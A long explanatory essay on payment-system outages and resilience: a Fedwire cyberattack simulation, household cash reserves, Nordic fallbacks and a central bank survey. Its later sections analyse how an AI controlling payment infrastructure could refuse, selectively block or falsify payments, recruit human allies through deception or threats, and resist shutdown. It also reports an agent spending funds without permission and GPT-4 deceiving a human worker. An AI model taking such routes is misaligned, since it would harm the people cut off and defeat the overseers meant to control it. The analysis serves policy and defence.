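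T2 still met its reliability target for 2025, with 99.8 percent availability. The target of 99.7 percent allows about 12 hours of failure over a year's business days. An annual average is a poor measure of the damage, since 12 hours of failure on one payday would harm far more people than three minutes every business day. A faulty software update caused two more T2 outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. The second lasted less than an hour.

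### Failed card payments and lost sales

Shoppers could keep using their cards during the T2 failure because card payments are approved at the till and settled between banks later. The approval step was disrupted on 1 June 2018, when a switch in one of Visa's European data centres partly failed and the backup did not take over properly. Visa told a British parliamentary committee that about 5.2 million of 51 million attempted payments failed over ten hours. At the worst moments, about a third failed.

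Visa counted failed payments, not lost sales. A customer who tried again, used another card or paid in cash still got the groceries.

CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, found that card spending in shops fell by about 40 percent and online spending by about half on 28 April 2025, the day of the power cut in Spain and Portugal. Some purchases were only postponed, such as food that families could buy the next day, but restaurants could not recover their lost lunches in the same way.

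Spain's main employers' association estimated that the power cut cost about €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of a year's output, which is a little over a third of one day's output. The estimate also covers stopped trains and idle factories, so the payment failures alone must have cost less.

Smaller failures can still cause hardship, even when banks and card networks keep working. In February 2026 a ransomware attack on BridgePay, an American payment processor, forced some shops and local governments to accept only cash (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike locked customers out of payroll services and delayed some wages.

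### A bank that receives money but cannot send it

No cyberattack has yet disabled a major American bank's payments for a day, so economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York simulated one using records of 2018 payments on Fedwire. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a full day but not send any. The attacked bank would accumulate money that other banks had expected to get back.

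In the basic scenario, every other bank keeps paying as usual. The simulation removes the attacked bank's outgoing payments and recalculates how much money each of the others has at the Federal Reserve that evening. A bank counts as impaired if its balance falls below

average balance over the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation of that balance

Suppose a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion. It counts as impaired if it ends the day below $8 billion, two standard deviations below normal. If the $3 billion it expected from the attacked bank doesn't arrive, it ends the day with $7 billion and is impaired.

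An attack on one of the five banks impaired, on average, 6 percent of other institutions, which held 38 percent of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The published version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the average to 31 percent of the network. The share is large because the five banks send about half of all Fedwire payments by value, many of them to each other.

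An "impaired" bank may still be able to pay its customers, as the bank in the example could with its remaining $7 billion. The economists measured impairment against past balances because they could not observe how much money each bank needed. They note that a shortage of reserves may not immediately empty the cash machines.

The damage grows if banks become worried and hold back their own payments. The value of the payments withheld can then exceed two and a half days of American output, or about $140 billion in 2018. That is around 5 percent of the $2.8 trillion or so that Fedwire carried on an average day that year. Much of the Fedwire total was for financial trades, so withholding these payments does not mean that the economy loses two and a half days of production.

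Duration matters more, as the other banks' combined shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. Using data from 2020, *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) estimated that it would grow from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion. The paper also found that an attack during the market turmoil of February and March 2020 would have had about 50 percent more impact than one during the rest of the year. The danger began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of extra money. A central bank could cover this kind of shortfall by lending, provided its own systems were working.

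The simulation probably overstates the effect of a typical attack because it assumes the bank has no other way to send payments. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) studied a real attack that took a technology supplier to American banks offline for several days. Backup plans at the supplier and the banks reduced the disruption to payments by more than half, and large banks coped better than small ones. Some banks that did not use the supplier ran short of money because expected payments didn't arrive. They borrowed or drew on their reserves, and sending payments after normal hours helped keep the shortage from spreading further.

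But an attack could also disable several banks at once. In the 2020 study, the failure of a technology supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks impaired banks that together held an average of 60 percent of the system's assets.

### How long cash at home would last

Cash still works when banks can't communicate, so one measure of a country's resilience is how many weeks of spending people hold in banknotes. Germans hold a lot of cash, and their central bank has measured it. In a 2018 survey, adults kept an average of about €1,360 at home or in safe deposit boxes, or roughly €2,300 per household, assuming about 1.7 adults in each. The average household spent about €2,700 a month, or €620 a week, so this cash would cover a little under four weeks of spending.

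€2,300 ÷ €620 per week ≈ 3.7 weeks

Most households would run out much sooner, because a few people with large hoards raise the average. Suppose one household in ten holds €14,000 and the other nine hold €1,000 each. The average is €2,300, but nine in ten households have enough for only 11 days. A household with no cash savings would have only the money in its members' wallets.

Some of the cash would also be hard to use in an outage. People could not reach their safe deposit boxes if the banks were shut, and shops without electricity might not be able to open their tills. Anyone who feared a long outage would probably hold on to some banknotes. The 2018 figures are old, and cards have since overtaken cash at shop tills in the euro area (Koroes, 2026, *Cards overtake cash at eurozone points of sale*).

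The cash could last longer if households postponed rent and bought only necessities, or if shops paid their staff in banknotes, which the staff would then spend again. But other employers would need someone to supply them with notes, as Irish publicans did for factories.

### Offline cards, emergency accounts and cash rules

Some cards can work for a time without a connection to the bank. The payment terminal checks that the card's chip is genuine and that the purchase is below a set limit. It stores the payment and sends it to the bank when the connection returns.

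Nobody can check a customer's balance during an outage. If 1,000 customers spend €40 each and the bank can't collect 2 percent of the money, someone loses €800. These losses accumulate until the outage ends, much as bad cheques did in Ireland. Limits on each purchase reduce the losses but make offline cards unsuitable for paying wages or suppliers.

The Nordic countries have done much of the preparation for sudden electronic outages, partly because their people use so little cash. The table separates legal duties from agreements and advice.

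| Country | Fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Banks must be able to meet extra demand for cash if electronic systems fail, and most staffed shops must accept cash | Law |
| Finland | Emergency accounts that an authority can open if a bank's own systems fail | Law |
| Denmark | Most staffed shops must accept cash, with exceptions such as at night | Law |
| Sweden | Offline card payments for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel | Central bank and industry agreed on a target of July 2026 |
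| Netherlands | Households should keep €70 per adult and €30 per child, for three days | Official advice |

Finland's emergency accounts would give customers somewhere to receive wages and a record of how much money they have if a large bank's computers failed for weeks, which offline cards can't do. Finnish banks have to keep copies of account data that the authorities could use to restore basic services. Denmark's central bank is developing what it calls a Dormant Emergency Bank, along with a backup system for card payments (O'Dwyer, 2026, *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks*). The Baltic countries are preparing their payment systems for electricity and telecommunications failures (Thiffault, 2026, *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*).

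Another proposal is digital money that passes directly between two phones or cards without a connection. Diakantonis (2026), in *When the lights go out, how will Europeans access their money?*, wants the EU and Britain to develop compatible currencies of this kind. The main difficulty is stopping someone from copying the money on a device and spending it twice. In August 2024 Federal Reserve staff found no evidence that any fully offline digital payment system was in regular use. Some services sold as offline still need a connection later to clear and settle the payment.

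### A survey of 25 central banks

Most countries are less prepared than the Nordic ones. On 1 December 2026, OMFIF, a central banking think tank, and the German company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70 percent considered a 24-hour failure of their country's largest payment provider a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Yet 92 percent said offline payments were unavailable in their country or available only in limited or proprietary forms.

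Jones (2026) reports in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques* that the 92 percent divided evenly between "unavailable" and "limited". The percentages imply that only about two central banks considered offline payments widely available. Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. Cash machines and delivery networks have shrunk as people use less cash, so they might also be unable to meet a sudden rise in demand for banknotes.

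The sample is small, and Giesecke+Devrient prints banknotes and sells digital payment technology, so it benefits from concern about the lack of alternatives. The central banks were also judging financial stability, not whether people could buy food. A one-day failure could seriously disrupt banks while most households got by on food they already had. Even so, the answers suggest that few countries could replace card payments at short notice.

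### Warnings about AI and cyberattacks

Financial authorities increasingly worry that AI will make it easier to cause outages deliberately. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, listed cyberattacks among the ways AI could threaten the financial system. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about the most advanced AI models and rated systemic cyber risk "severe". In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that AI systems able to act with little supervision could make attacks larger, faster and more sophisticated.

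These warnings came after the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Days later, Tronco reports, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of banks to discuss the danger.

Most serious failures still have ordinary causes. The T2, Visa and CrowdStrike failures were all accidents. EU financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in the first annual count under new rules, and only 10 percent involved cybersecurity, according to nocash.ro.

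Accidents are a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do. An attacker can look for ways to disable both hardware and its backup, which rarely fail together by accident, and can choose when to act. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that an attack on the worst possible day for the network would have 63 percent more impact than one on an average day, but they consider it unlikely that an attacker would have enough information to identify that day. They also suggest that an attacker could time the disruption for payday.

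An attack that altered records could cause a much longer outage than one that only switched off computers. After the T2 failure, the central banks knew which payments were waiting and could settle them once the system returned. If an attacker changed millions of account balances, the banks would first have to find out which were correct. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to close the banks until the banks had restored their systems. Shoppers could use cash and offline cards during the closure, but employers would still need a bank with reliable records to pay most wages. Emergency accounts like Finland's could help only if the attacker had not altered the backup copies too.

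## Whether an AI controller would differ from a sanctioning state

People who lost access to a payment system could usually turn to someone who still had it. Banks in Kyrgyzstan and China paid suppliers for Russian importers, and the Bank of England helped some Irish exporters when Dublin's banks were shut. An AI system that controlled payment infrastructure everywhere might leave no one else to turn to. No AI has anything like that control, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can already do with money, and from how people coped with past failures.

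### What AI agents can pay for

Ordinary consumers began sending agents to shop for them in 2026. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, attributes this to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A Mastercard tool called Agent Pay lets agents pay retailers and settle parking tickets. In one demonstration, the maker of a snack bar gave an agent $400 to cover the images, music, script and advertising for a social media campaign. Mastercard also launched a service that lets agents pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

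Agents also buy what they need for their own work. A developer puts stablecoins in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends them on computing power, current data, security checks on code or help from a more capable AI model. Nobody approves each purchase. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that many of these payments use x402, an open standard that requires no account with the seller.

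The crypto-tracing company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

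Most of these payments probably bought nothing from an independent seller. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. It classed 21 percent as fictitious because the money went back to the payer or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64 percent moved between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them.

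Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. At most $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day, could have been independent trade. Anyone could have produced the whole count for about $356,000 in network fees, so the count is poor evidence that agents have an economy of their own. These figures leave out purchases that agents make by card, which may total much more.

People still limit what agents spend. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers want to approve purchases themselves. The limits sometimes fail. An OpenAI agent spent $31 of a journalist's money on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation, and in June 2026 an OpenAI research model used test tokens without permission, as Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) describes. The tokens were almost worthless, and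 neither case resembles control of a payment system.

### How an AI could come to run payments

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, divides a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, an agent works out what to buy and from whom. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules check whether the agent has permission and whether the payment is legal. In the settlement layer, a system such as Fedwire changes the balances.

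Agents work mostly in the intent layer. Davidovic and Tourpe want to keep them out of settlement because an AI model can give different responses to the same request, whereas a settled payment has to be predictable and final. An agent confined to the intent layer can refuse to buy something for its own customer but can't stop anyone else's payment. To control other people's payments, an AI would have to run the authorisation or settlement layer, or the software that applies those layers' rules.

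There are already some commercial and practical reasons to give AI a larger role. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what payment software may do. In tests by the Bank for International Settlements, AI models with no special training managed a bank's cash in a settlement system, keeping money in reserve and sending urgent payments first. A system with that job could delay a payment without formally refusing it.

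The essay *Takeover Not Required*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI), argues that people will "willingly and enthusiastically" give AI control of the power grid, the financial system and the internet because doing so is profitable. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI systems. One firm studies every recommendation before trading. The other follows its AI blindly, makes many more trades and earns much more, so careful firms lose business to careless ones.

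In an online discussion from about 2014, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one participant similarly suggested that an AI could gain control by building "a world system that depends on" it. Another asked how the AI would do that. According to the MIRI essay, people would build such a system themselves.

The argument from competition applies more to banks and card networks than to central banks. A careless rival can't take the Federal Reserve's customers by offering faster settlement, because only the Federal Reserve can settle dollars on its own books. Central banks can therefore keep AI out of settlement for years with little disadvantage, although they may still use it to write and maintain their software.

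Taking control of a payment system back from an AI could be harder than refusing to hand it over. The economist Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that financial firms can't simply turn off AI systems they depend on, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault. The MIRI essay adds that a shutdown requires agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. A country that learned that its payment system's AI was dangerous would have a better reason for a shutdown, but it would have to accept a much longer outage.

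### Refusing, selecting and falsifying

An AI that controlled payment infrastructure could do three quite different things with it.

An AI controller could refuse all payments, but everyone would notice within minutes and have the same reason to help build a substitute. A government could order shops to give credit without persuading anyone that there was an emergency. The controller would also lose its ability to threaten people with exclusion, since they would already be excluded. The Bank of Kunlun had little reason to obey the United States once it had lost access to the dollar, and a whole population that couldn't pay for anything would have even less reason to obey the controller.

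Selective exclusion would give most people a reason not to help those excluded. Suppose the controller excludes one household in a thousand and warns that anyone who pays on that household's behalf will be next. The other 999 can still buy groceries, but would risk losing that ability if they helped. Turkish banks faced a similar choice when they dropped Russia's Mir cards under threat of US sanctions. The sanctioned judges in The Hague show how isolated an excluded person can be.

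Tools that could block payments selectively are already in development. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a prototype in which a "compliance agent" checks each payment between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent against a set of rules. It asks for any missing evidence, such as where the money came from, and the payment goes through only if it passes. The prototype is meant to enforce the law, but the same checks would work with any list of people to exclude.

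Falsified records are a different problem because payments would appear to work. Suppose a grocer sells a basket of food for €100 that cost her €97. She earns €3 if the payment is good and loses €97 if it later vanishes, so she breaks even when 3 percent of payments are bad. At 5 percent, she would have to charge about €102 to break even. Honest customers might go to a shop that takes cash, while customers who knew their balances were false wouldn't mind the higher price. The share of bad payments would rise until she had to stop accepting electronic payments. A small amount of falsification could do as much damage as an open refusal, provided people knew about it but couldn't tell which records were false.

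The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* warns that hostile governments and other outside groups could feed corrupted data into financial systems. An AI that already kept the records would be harder to catch than an outside attacker, because investigators would have to find copies it had never been able to change. With such copies, they could restore balances as of the date the copies were made, and the remaining disputes would be about later payments.

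### Five differences from a sanctioning state

**Coverage.** The United States and its allies have never controlled all the payment services a target could use, and the last few percent of coverage matter most. For complete coverage, an AI would have to control American, European, Chinese, Russian and Iranian systems as well as the card networks. Rival governments are unlikely to run their central payment systems on the same AI. The MIRI essay says each leading company is trying to build the single best system, but that the world may keep using many. Complete coverage would then require different AIs to cooperate. If they didn't, some banks would remain outside the controller's reach, and excluded people could turn to those banks, as Russian importers did.

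A sanctioning government relies on banks' fear. Some banks process forbidden payments anyway, as BNP Paribas did, and others refuse payments even after the government allows them, as happened with North Korea's frozen money. An AI that ran the payment systems itself wouldn't need to frighten or reassure banks. It could block payments directly and restore access as soon as someone complied, which would make its promises more believable than the promise of sanctions relief made to Iran in 2016.

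An AI controller could refuse payments immediately and without warning, whereas SWIFT disconnected the first Russian banks 16 days after the invasion of Ukraine. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* says that financial stress that once took days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe. Their model covers many AI systems reacting to the same information, so it is weak evidence about one system that deliberately stops payments. Speed would matter most in the first days, before people had organised cash and credit.

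A sanctions official has to investigate front companies one at a time. An AI that kept all payment records could search them all at once for workarounds. If a woman began buying food for her excluded brother, her grocery spending might double, and the AI could notice within a week.

An AI controller would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 10 million households are secretly helping an excluded relative. A test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 9,000 helpers and about 100,000 innocent households. Only about one in 12 flagged households would be helping anyone. If the controller excluded them all, there would be about ten times as many newly excluded households as there were excluded relatives to begin with, and most would have done nothing wrong. For half of the flagged households to be helpers, the test could wrongly flag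 only about one innocent household in 1,100. An AI with years of detailed records might manage that, but it still couldn't detect food bought with cash.

The United States loses some trade when it imposes sanctions, but its power stations keep running. An AI controller that blocked payments across an economy would depend on that same economy to run its computers. Suppose it refused all payments except the wages of power station workers. The workers would also need shops that accepted their money, the shops would need suppliers, and the suppliers would need fuel and staff. The AI would soon have to exempt much of the economy. It could avoid this only if it had machines that could supply its electricity, repairs and replacement parts without paid human work.

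Human defenders would have AI too. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says AI could help attackers strike several parts of the financial infrastructure at once, but also strengthens defence. This is reassuring only if the defenders' AI is independent of the AI they are trying to remove.

### The case for a halt

Every sanctioned country so far has had outsiders who could help it. The United Nations, for example, flew banknotes into Afghanistan from a country whose banks still worked. Nobody could do that if an AI controlled payments everywhere.

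Food in a modern city also passes through many businesses that hardly know each other. The table shows the chance that a delivery gets through the whole chain if each business has the same, independent chance of finding a way to pay its supplier.

| Chance at each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |

A business that can't pay today might find a way tomorrow. If each business had a new 90 percent chance of paying every day, nearly all of them would succeed within a few days, and their payments would just be late. Payments would stop only if the same businesses kept failing for the same reason. An AI that permanently controlled every payment network would cause this, because waiting or trying another bank wouldn't help.

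This case therefore depends on the controller covering almost every payment network, people failing to take the systems back, the refusal lasting longer than stocks of food and cash, and the substitutes failing. The last of these is plausible for the first week or two, since central banks told OMFIF in 2026 that few countries have working fallbacks for even a 24-hour outage. It is much less certain for the following months.

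The MIRI essay makes halting exchange sound easier than it would be through control of payments alone, because it considers the power grid and the internet together with finance. An AI that could turn off the electricity could stop most exchange without controlling payments.

### The case for friction

The opposing case starts from the fact that a payment network doesn't produce goods or skills. If every account stopped working tonight, the same wheat would be in the silos tomorrow, and the same drivers would know how to deliver flour. People would lose only their usual way of tracking who owes what, and they could do that on paper.

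Recording purchases by hand would be tedious but manageable. Suppose a town has 20,000 adults who each make ten purchases a week, for a total of 200,000 entries. A clerk who writes one entry a minute for 40 hours completes 2,400, so the town would need about 83 clerks, or 0.4 percent of its adults. It would need fewer if people kept weekly tabs at a few shops. Payments between distant towns would be harder because a wholesaler can't judge whether a thousand unfamiliar shopkeepers will pay, but local governments or groups of shops could settle one larger bill for all of them.

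People need a reason to accept IOUs as payment. Irish cheques circulated because people expected the banks to reopen, and perhaps nobody would expect that while an AI controlled the banks' systems. A government could give IOUs value by promising to accept them for taxes. It could also print notes, if it had paper and presses that didn't depend on the AI. Forgery and bad debts would add to the cost of these substitutes.

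Rationing can keep people fed even when payment doesn't work at all. A government can order farms and warehouses to release food, give each household a fixed share and promise to pay the owners later. Such a system would be wasteful and unfair to some people. But if people can still get bread, medicine and heating, the supply of necessities hasn't stopped, even if most ordinary trade has.

Friction is the more likely outcome if the AI controls payments but not electricity, phones, transport or the police. The argument also depends on governments still functioning, people trusting them enough to accept paper promises, and households having enough food for the days or weeks it takes to organise. The last condition might not hold. In the first winter in Afghanistan, many families couldn't reach their savings in time to buy food.

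Selective exclusion could be worse for its victims than a refusal to process any payments. A town in which nobody can pay has good reason to open a paper ledger, but an excluded family has to persuade its neighbours to keep one for its benefit while their own cards still work. That family could be unable to buy or sell even if the economy as a whole showed little disruption.

### Paying people to cooperate

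An AI that controlled payments might gain far more by charging a fee on them than by blocking them. A fee of 0.01 percent on the roughly $2 trillion that CHIPS settles each business day would bring in about $200 million a day, or $50 billion a year, enough to pay a million people $50,000 each. Blocking the payments would bring in nothing and give everyone a reason to find and remove the AI.

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperate against humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money by trading or research and buy or rent more computers. They would also need property that people couldn't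 easily shut down, so they might recruit human allies through deception, threats, promises or business opportunities, and ask them to rent servers and buildings.

Karnofsky doesn't discuss whether such an AI should stop payments. He mainly discusses AIs that eventually overpower humans by force. But nearly every early step he describes requires a working payment system, since the AIs would need to pay rent to landlords and pay recruits in money that shops accept. If AIs needed human help, stopping payments would remove their simplest way of buying it.

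Threatening people can be cheaper than paying them, because a threat costs nothing if everyone obeys it. An AI controller would probably do best with both. It could pay most people who cooperated and exclude a few who didn't, which would show everyone else that the threat was real. But the people it excluded would have less to lose and more reason to build alternative payment systems.

An AI that controls a payment system may not need to threaten anyone, because removing it would cause an outage. Bessent was unwilling to risk the global financial system over Iran, and a government might be just as unwilling to switch off its own payment system to remove an AI that had so far done nothing obviously wrong.

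The argument that an AI controller would pay people rather than stop payments depends on the AI needing human work and on people accepting its money because they either don't know or don't care who is paying. The argument fails if the AI can supply itself with machines and energy, if its goal is to cause a collapse, or if faulty software makes it stop payments by mistake. After a mistaken stoppage, engineers would at least be free to repair the system.

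### Denton's proposal to use payments against AI

People could also use control of payments to restrain AI. Peter Denton, who works on payment operations at the Bank of England, proposes this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog where the bank's staff give their own views. The post starts from Farrell and Newman's theory of hubs. Agents need money to hire people, rent computers and buy advertising, so cutting off an agent's access to the hubs could act as a "kill switch" even when its software runs on computers in many countries.

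He suggests that authorities could require people to register the wallets that agents control, restrict what agents buy, cap the amount or number of their payments, and flag unusual activity. Governments could also prepare powers to deny agents service in dangerous situations. People would keep their ordinary access to banking. If fears about AI proved exaggerated, governments could relax the rules, which is easier than reversing a decision never to build something.

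The experience of sanctioned states suggests that such a switch would be more likely to slow a determined agent than to stop it. Russian importers hired payment agents, and an AI could hire a person. Denton mentions that GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. If a person charged $5 to make each payment, a 10-cent purchase of data would cost 51 times as much, but renting $10,000 of computing would cost only 0.05 percent more. A ban would therefore be most effective against agents that make many tiny purchases, unless somebody gave the agent an unregistered wallet and let it spend freely.

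Denton expects crypto to leave some control in place, because most users still need an exchange to convert their tokens and stablecoin issuers are likely to become chokepoints too. He thinks even imperfect enforcement could make payments difficult enough to limit harmful behaviour. That is a reasonable aim when dealing with an ordinary agent with a small budget, but it is a weaker defence against the hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers Karnofsky describes, who could earn money through companies that human allies legally owned.

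The proposal also requires people to keep control over who is denied service. Banks will be tempted to let AI decide which agents look suspicious, since agents may make far more payments than human staff could review. If that AI became untrustworthy, it would already have the list of registered wallets, the spending caps and the power to deny service. It could lift the restrictions on other AI agents, and if it also checked people's payments, it could restrict those too.
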